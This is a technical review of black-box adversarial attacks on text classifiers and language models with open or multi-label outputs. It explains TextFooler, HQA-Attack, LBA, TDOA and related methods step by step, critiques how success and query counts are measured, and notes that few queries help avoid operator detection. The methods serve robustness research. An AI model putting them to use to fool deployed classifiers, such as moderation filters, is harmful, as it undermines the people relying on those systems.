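# Query-efficient black-box attacks on classifiers with open or unbounded label sets

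## Open label sets, label-only access and small query budgets

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam for emails. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, although a person would still put it in the right one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first such attacks on spam filters to 2004 and an effective gradient-based method against neural networks to 2013. Most attacks on text classifiers since then assume that the model picks its answer from a fixed, known list and that the attacker can query the model as often as the search requires. Neither assumption holds for many systems now used as classifiers. A language model can reply with three labels or with one that wasn't among the options, and a commercial service charges for each query.

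### Basic terms

An adversarial example is an altered input that succeeds in this way. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library for testing language models, illustrate the idea with a single word: replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a short compliment to an actor moves a sentiment classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the requirement for text as a pair of conditions:

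$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $X$ the original text, $X_{\text{adv}}$ the altered text, and $\epsilon$ the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Without the second condition, the problem is trivial, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by writing a different text.

Programs usually compute similarity from embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word, text or image so that similar items lie close together. In an invented two-number embedding, "glad" might be (0.9, 0.1), "happy" (0.8, 0.2) and "invoice" (0.1, 0.9). The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike they are. It is about 0.99 for "glad" and "happy", and about 0.22 for "glad" and "invoice".

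The victim model is the model under attack. A white-box attacker knows the victim's internals, as with a model whose weights anyone can download, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a translation website. A black-box attacker can still use a surrogate model, which the attacker holds locally and attacks in the victim's place. NIST calls this a "substitute model". For example, an attacker might train a small sentiment model on a laptop, alter a review until that model misclassifies it, and then send the altered review to the victim. If the victim also misclassifies it, the attack has transferred.

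A targeted attack on a picture of a kitten succeeds only if the classifier returns a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than "kitten".

An attack depends heavily on what each query returns. A soft label includes a score for each category (positive 0.93, negative 0.07), so the attacker can see that a change has pushed the text part of the way towards an error. A hard label is only the answer, "positive", and it stays the same until the text crosses the boundary. Which one an attacker gets depends on the service as much as on the model. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treats GPT-4o as a source of hard labels only. Yet OpenAI (2023) uses GPT-4o to sort news headlines in its guide to log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model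 gives to each piece of its output, and a later copy of the guide recommends them for judging confidence in a classification. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tests a class of products, several of them released in September and October 2026, that take a question with a closed list of answers and return a probability for each. The label-only setting therefore fits an attacker who sees only what an application shows its users, such as a tag on a post or a translated sentence, but it doesn't describe every developer with an account.

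The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker will send to the victim. With a budget of five per text, an attacker can send at most five altered versions of one review. Queries sent beforehand to label training texts for a surrogate model are counted separately.

### Four ways a label set can be open

The mildest departure from a fixed list is an answer of varying length. Emotion tagging is the usual example, because a short message can express joy and surprise at once. *GoEmotions* (2020), a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, offers its annotators 27 emotions and "neutral". According to the counts in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), 83% of the comments carry one label, 15% two, 2% three and 0.2% four or more. Language models produce the same kind of output when the prompt asks for it: *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026)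 gives GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the GoEmotions list with the instruction to select all labels that apply. Wang and colleagues, who call outputs of this sort "dynamic outputs", define the multi-label case as

$$y^1, y^2, \dots, y^w = f_{\text{multi}}(x), \qquad 1 \leq w \leq m, \qquad y \in \{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_m\}$$

where $x$ is the input text, $C_1$ to $C_m$ are the labels on the list, and $w$ is the number of labels that the model returns for this text. Every label comes from the list, and only $w$ is unknown in advance. That is enough to make the output space very large. Six labels allow 63 different non-empty answers, and the 28 labels of GoEmotions allow more than 268 million, so an attacker cannot simply treat each combination as a class of its own.

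A language model can also leave the list. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt offers Sadness, Joy, Love, Anger, Fear and Surprise, and the model answers "Happy". Their definition for this case is

$$y = f_{\text{LLMs}}(x), \qquad y \text{ may} \notin \{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_m\}$$

The definition uses "may" because the attacker has no guarantee that the answer will be one of the $m$ strings they expect. It does not specify what the model returns. A language model that tags several emotions at once can show both kinds of variation together, but Wang and colleagues mainly analyse them separately.

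How often models answer outside the label list depends on the model and the prompt. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, ran seven open models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters on GoEmotions. Between 1% and 19% of the answers matched no label when the prompt contained the list, and between about 19% and 49% when it did not. For one comment that annotators had labelled "love", the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State". Stronger models and models trained for the task leave the list much less often. Piccolo and colleagues found that only 9 of 50,532 answers from GPT-6 Luna contained no class or more than one. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, trained taggers for eBay on 112 conversation topics and saw invented labels, such as "shipping-issue", in 0.11% to 0.26% of test cases.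 Their production system maps common inventions to the nearest real topic or discards them, so an outsider would never see them. An attacker will thus rarely see a stray label from a current commercial model with the list in its prompt. This form of openness is common with small models and with prompts that omit the list.

In other systems a list exists but outsiders do not have it. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, a commercial image tagger with an unpublished list of several thousand labels. Each query returned at most ten labels, the number varied from image to image, and their scores did not add up to one. An attacker could learn that a label existed only by receiving it, so the label set was open from the attacker's point of view even though it was closed for Google.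 They cite Google Photos as a stricter case because it showed labels with no scores.

With free text, there is no list of labels on either side. Wang and colleagues treat machine translation as classification in which each correct translation is a label, which makes the label set infinite. For example, a French translation of "The shop is closed today" may use *magasin* or *boutique* for "shop", so a system can change its output from one to the other without making a mistake.

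### Why word-replacement attacks stall

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, is a standard method for text and shows clearly what an attack needs from its victim. It starts by deleting each word of the text in turn and sending the shortened text to the victim. If $Y$ is the original label and $F_Y$ the victim's score for it, the importance of word $w_i$ is the fall in that score:

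$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

When the deletion changes the label, the formula adds the rise in the new label's score. The attack sorts the words by importance, drops function words such as "the" and "when", and starts with the most important word. It finds up to 50 close synonyms in an embedding and keeps those that have the same part of speech and preserve the sentence's meaning. It then queries the victim once for each remaining synonym. If any of them change the label, the attack picks the version closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the score of $Y$ the most and moves on to the next word.

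The method thus uses two signals from the victim, a score that falls gradually and a label that either changes or does not. To see what happens to these signals, suppose three imaginary victims tag the emotion of the text "The parcel came early and the note was lovely".

| Word deleted | Single-label tagger with scores | Multi-label tagger, labels only | Language model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
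| none | Joy 0.80 | Joy, Surprise, Love | Joy |
| parcel | Joy 0.79 | Joy, Surprise, Love | Joy |
| early | Joy 0.71 | Joy, Love | Happy |
| lovely | Joy 0.42 | Joy, Surprise | Joy |

Against the single-label tagger, "lovely" ranks first with a score of 0.38, followed by "early" at 0.09 and "parcel" at 0.01. Against the multi-label tagger, "early" and "lovely" tie because deleting either one removes one label. Label scores would help only partly, because the attack would have to follow three of them and a deletion that lowers Joy might raise Love. Against the language model, only deleting "early" changes the answer, and the new answer is just another name for the same feeling, but the attack would still start with that word.

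The rule of stopping when the output changes also fails. If a synonym turns "Joy, Surprise, Love" into "Joy, Love", the output has changed, but the labels still describe a happy message. If a language model's answer changes from "Joy" to "Happy", the search ends with a recorded success, although the two labels mean nearly the same thing. In translation, replacing almost any word alters the output string, so the attack would stop after its first step. The attacker can instead require every original label to disappear, but then removing two of three labels counts as no progress. Targeted attacks are also harder when the label list is hidden, because the attacker may not know which labels exist.

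Attacks designed for hard labels work without scores, but they still need to detect when the label has changed. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, replaces words at random until the label changes, then estimates the importance of each position from how often changes there accompany a new label. It detects a new label with the test $f(x) \neq f(x')$, which compares two single labels, and any errors in that test carry over into all its later estimates.

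Older attacks are less effective on open label sets, but they don't fail completely. Morris and colleagues separate an attack's goal from its search method, so a programmer can give an old search a new goal, such as an output that shares no words with the original translation. Wang and colleagues ran five existing hard-label attacks against three multi-label emotion models. On average, these attacks removed between 10% and 28% of a text's original labels, using roughly 9 to 23 queries per text. One of them, HQA, removed 20% of the labels from a multi-label DistilBERT model, but changed the answer of a single-label DistilBERT on 37.5% of texts from the same dataset. The two figures measure different things, and HQA used about 34 queries per text in the single-label test against 9 in the multi-label test, so the open label set explains only part of the gap. The older methods did better against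 language models that answered with one label from a list in the prompt. The strongest of the five against these models, CE Attack, succeeded on 56% to 67% of texts, using 12 to 17 queries per text.

### Why few queries matter

TextFooler needs more queries for longer texts. Against BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Attacks also need more queries when they can't see the classifier's scores. In image experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, a targeted attack took a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all its probabilities and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. NIST calls reducing queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks and says recent successful attacks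 typically use fewer than 1,000.

The most obvious constraint is money. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-screening service that in 2018 charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, which puts a million-query attack at about $2,400. At the same price, the 1,000 full-length reviews in TextFooler's test would have cost some $2,700. Laboratories and some criminals could afford these sums, but they are high for changing the label on a film review. Rate limits and slow responses also slow attacks down. At an assumed limit of one query per second, an attack that needs 2.7 million queries for a single image takes about a month.

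Guo and colleagues point out that sending many similar inputs raises the risk that the operator will notice the attacker. A word-replacement search sends hundreds of copies of one text that differ by a word or two, and a defender can look for this pattern by comparing incoming queries. An attacker who sends only one altered version of each text avoids creating this pattern but can't correct a bad guess.

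## How success and queries are counted

When an attacker gets only one guess per text, the main measure of success is the share of guesses that work. That share depends on what researchers count as a change of label, and the query count depends on which queries they include. These conventions differ even among three closely related attacks from 2025. TDOA, by Wang and colleagues, targets classifiers with open label sets. *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CEMA, which uses one altered text against several tasks at once, such as classification and translation. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents VDBA, which prepares its altered texts without querying the victim model.

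### Attack success rate

For a victim that returns one label per text, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked texts whose label changes:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the victim, $x_i$ an original text, $\tilde{x}_i$ its altered version and $n$ the number of texts. The bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. If 90 of 200 labels change, the ASR is 45%.

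Many researchers also require that the victim classified the original correctly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and describes this as the usual implicit assumption. The formal definition in the CEMA paper includes it too, while TDOA only compares the victim's outputs before and after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly. The attack changes the labels of 32 of these and 12 of the other 20, and five of those 12 become correct by accident. The ASR is 40% on the correctly classified texts and 44% on all texts. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would incorrectly give 47%, because it includes errors that the classifier had already made.

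With open label sets, there is often no correct label to compare a classifier's output with. TDOA's multi-label victim models were trained on the 28 labels of GoEmotions, but the test texts are tweets labeled with six emotions and film reviews labeled from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" is not a GoEmotions label, so the only usable reference is the victim model's output on the original text.

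### Scoring several labels at once

The label-intersection attack success rate (LI-ASR), which Wang and colleagues introduced with TDOA, measures how many of the original labels disappear:

$$\text{LI-ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|y_i^{\text{ori}} \cap y_i^{\text{adv}}\right|}{\left|y_i^{\text{ori}}\right|}$$

The set $y_i^{\text{ori}}$ holds the labels of the original text and $y_i^{\text{adv}}$ those of the altered text. The numerator counts the labels in both sets. For a text that the victim originally tagged Joy, Surprise and Love, some possible outcomes are:

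| Labels after the attack | Original labels that remain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Joy, Anger, Fear | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Joy, Surprise, Love, Anger | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Anger, Sadness | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Admiration, Excitement | 0 of 3 | 1 |

New labels don't affect the score. This suits an attacker who wants to remove a tag, but it misses the harm that added tags can cause. If a website hides every post tagged Anger, adding Anger to a cheerful post gets it hidden, yet the attack scores 0. The Jaccard distance, a standard measure of how much two sets differ, counts added labels as well as removed ones. It divides the number of labels that appear in only one set by the number of distinct labels across both. It gives 0.25 for the added Anger and 0.8 for "Joy, Anger, Fear".

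The average also does not show how the lost labels are spread across texts. An LI-ASR of 40% could mean that 40% of the texts lost all their labels, or that every text lost two labels out of five. Also reporting the share of texts that lose every original label would help distinguish these cases. When the victim returns a single label, each text's score can only be 0 or 1, so LI-ASR is the same as ASR.

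### New labels with the old meaning

For language models, TDOA counts an attack as successful if $y_{\text{adv}} \neq y_{\text{ori}}$, so a change from "Joy" to "Happy" is a success. CEMA and VDBA use the same kind of inequality, and none of the three papers describes merging synonyms. The VDBA prompt tells the model to use only the listed labels, which should reduce the problem. But *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models understand implied meaning, notes that models frequently produce other labels even when the prompt forbids it. It also calls mapping between label sets standard practice in emotion benchmarking. For example, one lexicon links about 27,000 words to a small set of basic emotions.

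The mapping can be automatic. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which uses language models to mark personal data in web traffic, embeds each invalid label and replaces it with the valid label that has the highest cosine similarity, or rejects it if that similarity is not above a threshold. A fixed table of synonyms would be simpler but would miss some cases. The largest topic tagger that Kasliwal and Singh tested rarely used labels outside its list, but it produced 29 different ones.

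Merging synonyms removes only some of the doubtful successes, because the listed labels can themselves be close in meaning. Suppose an attack on ten texts produces these five changes and leaves the other five labels as they were:

| Before | After | Different string | Different after merging synonyms | Different polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Happy | yes | no | no |
| Joy | joy. | yes | no | no |
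| Love | Joy | yes | yes | no |
| Sadness | Anger | yes | yes | no |
| Fear | Joy | yes | yes | yes |

The attack success rate is 50% if any difference in the string counts, 30% after merging synonyms, and 10% if the emotion must switch between positive and negative. The papers on TDOA, CEMA and VDBA don't count invented labels and neighbouring labels separately, so it is unknown how much each adds to the published results. In the film-review data, a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a full success. TDOA's premise is that an attack should push a text out of a broad group such as "positive", so the share of texts that leave their broad group would be a more direct test of the method.

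### Labels that change without an attack

A language model can give different answers to the same text, so an experiment that queries it once before and once after an alteration will count some of these differences as successes. This variation depends mainly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable word. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that hardware effects can still make answers differ at zero, and that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

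In *Exploring the Feasibility of LLMs for Automated Music Emotion Annotation* (2025), GPT-4o assigned emotion labels to the same 400 samples three times at temperature zero. It gave 385 samples the same label every time, and the other 15 the same label in two runs out of three. For each of those 15 samples, two of the three pairs of runs differ, so 30 of the 1,200 pairs differ overall, or 2.5%. An "attack" that resubmitted the original unchanged would therefore have an ASR of about 2.5%.

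Consistency between runs varied in other tests. In *What About Emotions?* (2025), GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each labelled the emotions in app reviews three times. Agreement between runs of the same model was at least 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when the runs agree completely. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports much larger variation at high temperatures. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, the consistency of Mistral Large over three runs fell from 0.97 to 0.83 in one of its two studies and from 0.91 to 0.61 in the other. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) found GPT-4o noticeably less consistent than the older GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7.

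In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy and related scores over five runs never exceeded 0.008 at temperature zero. Individual labels may still have changed between runs, because accuracy stays the same if three labels change from right to wrong and three others change from wrong to right. Attack researchers need a count of the texts whose labels change, such as the inconsistency rate in *LLM4Trust* (2026), which is the share of samples whose output differs between repeated runs.

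Repeated tries add to the noise. TDOA-5, a variant of TDOA, prepares five altered versions of each text and succeeds if any of them changes the label. If labels change by chance in 2.5% of tries, five tries produce at least one change in at most $1 - 0.975^5 \approx 12\%$ of texts, and in fewer if the same few borderline texts cause most of the changes. Noise at this level can't explain TDOA's single-try results, which range from 32% to 51% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it could explain a gap of two or three points between rival attacks. Researchers can measure the noise by resending each original text as many times as the attack sends altered versions, with the same prompt and settings.

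### Random damage

An attack should also do better than untargeted edits. As a control in their CEMA tests, Wang and colleagues deleted the last character from 40% of the words in each text, without choosing which words. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 then translated and classified the damaged text.

| Texts and victim | ASR of random deletion | ASR of CEMA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, ChatGPT-4o | 14.20% | 32.05% | 17.85 |
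| Tweets, Claude 3.5 | 17.65% | 36.80% | 19.15 |
| Film reviews, ChatGPT-4o | 15.33% | 38.63% | 23.30 |
| Film reviews, Claude 3.5 | 16.27% | 37.12% | 20.85 |

Random deletion reached between 40% and 48% of CEMA's success rate without a surrogate model or preparatory queries. CEMA still has a clear advantage, but it is about half as large as the headline figures suggest. The random figures already include any run-to-run variation, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

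The control is only approximate because it damages texts differently from CEMA, which combines character and word edits and keeps only versions above a similarity threshold. A closer control would change as many words as the attack, draw replacements from the same source and apply the same threshold, but choose the words and replacements at random. TDOA mainly replaces words with synonyms, so its natural control is random synonym replacement. Its main tables compare it with ten other attacks on multi-label models and five on language models, but not with random replacement, so they don't show how much of TDOA's success comes from choosing the right words.

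### The number of labels

A victim with many similar labels changes its answer more easily. Wang and colleagues tested this with VDBA by attacking film reviews on four RoBERTa classifiers that had learned from different datasets:

| Victim's training data | Labels | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 3 sentiments | 33.76% |
| Film reviews | 5 sentiments | 45.03% |
| GoEmotions | 28 emotions | 85.68% |
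| Questions | 6 question types | 19.37% |

Among the first three, the ASR rises with the number of labels. Part of this rise is expected by chance. A victim that picked labels uniformly at random would change its answer in 67% of cases with three labels, 80% with five and 96% with 28. But this rate rises by only a fifth from five labels to 28, while the ASR almost doubles. A more likely reason is that the finer labels are closer in meaning. A small edit can change the prediction from "admiration" to "approval", both GoEmotions labels, but changing it from "positive" to "negative" takes a larger edit.

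People also find such fine distinctions hard. Three to five annotators labeled each comment in *GoEmotions*, and they all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments, according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. If an attack changes the label of a comment that annotators disagreed on, the new label may be no worse than the original.

The four victims differ in subject as well as in labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. The question classifier has six labels but the lowest ASR, and a film review has no correct question type. Wang and colleagues conclude that ASR rises with the number of labels only when the training data and the attacked texts are of the same kind. Still, an ASR of 86% on one victim and 45% on another is weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Comparisons between attacks need the same victim and the same label list.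 This also limits what one can conclude from TDOA's two sets of results, since its multi-label victims have 28 emotion labels and its language models have five or six labels.

### Which queries count

Suya and colleagues define query access as the ability to query the victim before sending the final altered input. Under this definition, an attack that sends only finished texts makes no queries, and VDBA reports zero. TDOA also sends one finished text but reports one query. CEMA reports 100, the number of auxiliary texts that the victim labels for training the surrogate model. The victim also labels 50 auxiliary texts for TDOA, but the query column in TDOA's tables omits them.

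It is clearer to report three numbers. Set-up queries obtain labels for the auxiliary texts, and the attacker pays for them once. Attack queries guide the changes to one particular text. Tries are the finished versions that the attacker may send before the experiment records a failure. With $S$ set-up queries, $a$ attack queries and $t$ tries per text, the average cost for $N$ texts is

$$\text{queries per text} = \frac{S}{N} + a + t$$

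For TDOA, $S$ is 50 and $a$ is 0:

| Texts attacked | One try each | Five tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 55 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 5.03 |

"One query per text" is therefore a fair description of a large campaign but misleading for a single review. In the tests on GPT-4o with tweets, CE Attack used about 17 queries per text and succeeded on 58.0%. TDOA with five tries succeeded on 63.7%, but it needs fewer queries than CE Attack only if the attacker has at least five texts to alter. However many texts the attacker alters, they must also have 50 suitable auxiliary texts, which TDOA takes from the texts under attack.

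Query totals for a whole test set can exaggerate the difference between attacks. The VDBA paper lists zero queries for its own method and 47,360 for BAE, a word-replacement attack, against one film-review classifier. The test covered 2,210 reviews, so BAE used about 21 queries per review. Guo and colleagues use a stricter count for their own attack, LBA, and its rivals, in which every query counts against the budget, including those that produce the first successful version.

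Extra tries raise the success rate considerably, from 40.8% with one try to 63.7% with five for TDOA on GPT-4o with tweets. If the tries were independent, five would succeed on about 93% of texts, so the five versions of a text often fail together. Extra tries also require an attacker who either sees the result of each try or doesn't mind the failures. Someone testing versions of an advert through a private account may be in that position, but only the one-try figure is relevant to someone who can submit a job application just once.

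Papers often test rival attacks under limits that don't suit them. The VDBA tests allow other methods 35 queries per text and the CEMA tests allow 55, although some of these methods were built for larger budgets. Suya and colleagues found the same problem in image research. When they gave a weak older method a surrogate model, its results overturned the claim of the paper that had used it as a baseline. They also recommend comparing attacks by running time, because query counts leave out local computation. CEMA, for example, trains six surrogate models, which takes about four minutes each on one graphics card.

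### Whether the text keeps its meaning

A changed label counts as an error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Most papers check this with cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and altered texts. TDOA reports average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.98 on classification tasks, but scores depend on the embedding model. TDOA uses T5, so its scores aren't directly comparable to those of Guo and colleagues, who use the Universal Sentence Encoder. Similarity can also stay high when the one word that determines the correct label has changed, because the rest of the sentence is the same.

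*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed that similarity thresholds can greatly change an attack's ASR. People rated whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one altered film review, a "romantic ride" had become a "sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's thresholds until people agreed on average, at a cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The ASR fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and by at least 71 percentage points on the other four datasets.

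The same experiments show why success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Under identical constraints with strict thresholds, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's (12.0% against 10.6%), although it used far more queries. TextFooler had appeared stronger earlier because it accepted looser synonyms.

More recent attacks have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues (July 2026) tested five attacks that use only predicted labels, including LBA, on a BERT sentiment classifier. Each attack altered the same 50 short and 50 long reviews, chosen at random, and ten volunteers labelled the altered reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often they gave the original label, next to the average cosine similarity from the main experiment at the same query budget.

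| Attack | Short reviews: cosine | Short reviews: original label | Long reviews: cosine | Long reviews: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 0.75 | 62.8% | 0.85 | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.84 | 66.0% | 0.94 | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 0.84 | 67.5% | 0.92 | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.85 | 65.2% | 0.90 | 88.3% |
| LBA | 0.87 | 70.4% | 0.98 | 90.6% |

For short reviews, people gave the original label only 63% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They gave it more often for long reviews, probably because replacing a few words leaves plenty of other evidence. Cosine similarity roughly tracks human judgement in this table. Every average of 0.90 or more goes with at least 87% agreement, and every lower average goes with 70% or less. Similarity is less useful for ranking similar attacks, and with 50 reviews per attack, a gap of a few points between two rows may be chance.

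The volunteers' accuracy on the unaltered reviews is missing, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) includes this control. Its 378 adult participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of original texts and 71.9% of altered ones, and the drop was statistically significant for five of the nine attacks. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it labeled 91.5% of the original short reviews correctly but gave the original label to only 66.2% of LBA's altered versions at a smaller query budget. That drop is harder to interpret, because changes that make BERT misclassify a review may have the same effect on GPT-4o.

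*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the worst recent result. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% were nonsense. The 7% figure may be unusually low because the sample contained only fact-checking texts, nearly all from attacks on a model hardened against them.

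*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real ASR" (attack success rate), which counts only successful attacks that people judge to have kept the text's meaning. For LBA on short reviews, multiplying the 93.6% ASR by the 70.4% human agreement gives a real ASR of about 66%. This estimate is imprecise because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews.

TDOA reports only cosine similarity, so a comparable correction isn't possible for it. Emotion labels would also need a stricter test than film reviews do. Replacing "annoyed" with "furious" keeps the general sense of a complaint, but it can change the right answer from "annoyance" to "anger". Annotators would have to label both the original and the altered text from the victim classifier's own label list, without knowing which was which.

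## Searching by repeated queries to the victim model

Instead of training a surrogate model, an attacker can query the victim repeatedly for each text and use each answer to choose the next change. This requires no training data, but it takes dozens or hundreds of queries per text when the victim returns only labels. The methods below were all developed for classifiers that return one label from a fixed list. They all rely on the test $f(x') \neq f(x)$, which fails in different ways when the label set is open.

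### Replacing at random, then restoring

TextFooler starts from the original text and changes it word by word to lower the victim's score for the original label. Without scores, an attack can't tell whether a change that leaves the label the same has helped. Most hard-label attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that the victim misclassifies, then make it more like the original while keeping it misclassified.

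Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, describe a typical version. The attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random choices from about 50 synonyms each until the label changes. It then tries to put the original words back, beginning with the one that brings the text closest to the original. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier labels "The soup was warm and the staff were kind" as Positive:

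| Query | Text sent | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The broth was tepid and the crew were gentle | Negative | start from here |
| 2 | The soup was tepid and the crew were gentle | Negative | keep "soup" |
| 3 | The soup was tepid and the staff were gentle | Negative | keep "staff" |
| 4 | The soup was warm and the staff were gentle | Positive | go back to "tepid" |
| 5 | The soup was tepid and the staff were kind | Negative | keep "kind" |

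After five queries, only one word is still changed, although a person might also hesitate over the label because "tepid" is not really praise. Longer texts take more queries. Restoring $n$ words takes $n$ queries if the first attempt works every time, and up to $n(n+1)/2$ if the attack has to try every remaining word before one works. For 20 words, that is between 20 and 210 queries.

Against a small convolutional network, the random start changed 31% to 43% of the words on five datasets. With a budget of 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack reduced this to between 3% and 11%. Besides restoring original words, it looks for closer synonyms for the words that must stay changed. It tries five random synonyms for a word, keeps the best one that preserves the wrong label, and then works out which direction in the embedding space makes the text more similar to the original. LeapAttack, an earlier method,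 uses random samples to estimate the orientation of the victim's decision boundary and chooses words based on that estimate. Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on Google's and Alibaba's commercial language services, with 100 film reviews and 350 queries for each. HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words on Google's service and 6.2% on Alibaba's, compared with 10.7% and 7.2% for LeapAttack.

Suppose the victim in the soup example is a language model, and it answers query 4 with "Favourable" instead of "Positive". The strings differ, so the search keeps "warm" restored. Restoring "kind" as well would give back the original sentence and label, so the search stops at "The soup was warm and the staff were gentle" and records a success. Restoration makes a loose test worse because it looks for the smallest edit that still changes the output, and that edit often changes only the wording of the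 answer. In translation, restoration would usually leave just one synonym substitution in the text.

The attacker can repair the rule by sorting answers into groups and comparing the groups:

$$G(f(x')) \neq G(f(x))$$

Here $G$ returns the group of an answer. "Favourable" and "Positive" would be in the same group, so the search would go back to "tepid". For a victim that returns several labels, the strict rule that every original label must disappear works better with a random start than with TextFooler's gradual search, since a heavily damaged text can lose three labels at once. However, fewer random starts will pass under this rule, so the first stage uses more of the query budget. If the victim's answers vary from run to run, one lucky answer can make the search keep a useless change. Asking twice before each decision helps, but doubles the number of queries.

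### LBA: sampling instead of stepping through positions

HQA-Attack and LeapAttack settle one position after another, and the set of words they can still change keeps shrinking. Guo and colleagues argue that this rules out good combinations. LBA begins with the same random start and restores some words, but then samples from the positions that still differ from the original. Each round has four steps:

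1. Pick one of these positions at random and put a random synonym there. The same position can come up many times.
2. Calculate an acceptance value for this new version on the attacker's own computer.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and a constant $\beta$. If it is below the acceptance value, send the version to the victim and continue from it. Otherwise discard it, at no cost in queries.
4. If the victim's label is wrong, record a flip for that position and try to restore more original words.

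The acceptance value comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way of drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly:

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x' \mid x^*)}\right), \qquad \pi(x') = A(x')\,Q(x')$$

In this formula, $x^*$ is the current text and $x'$ the new version. $Q$ measures quality as a weighted sum of similarity to the original (0.25), reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). $A$ contains what the attack has learned from the victim:

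$$A(x') = \frac{e^{n_j}}{\sum_t e^{n_t}}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of flips recorded so far for position $j$, the one just changed. Each extra flip multiplies a position's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. The two $g$ terms reduce to $e^{S(x^*)-S(x')}$, which stays close to 1, where $S$ is similarity to the original. As printed, this factor slightly favours the less similar text, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a guide towards texts that keep their meaning.

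For example, suppose the new version changes a position with one flip, while the current text came from a position with two. The new version has quality 0.60 and similarity 0.84, and the current text has quality 0.72 and similarity 0.88. Then $\alpha \approx 0.37 \times 0.83 \times 1.04 \approx 0.32$, and with $\beta = 1$ LBA would send the new version 32% of the time. If the new version's position had three flips instead, $\alpha$ would be 1 and LBA would always send it.

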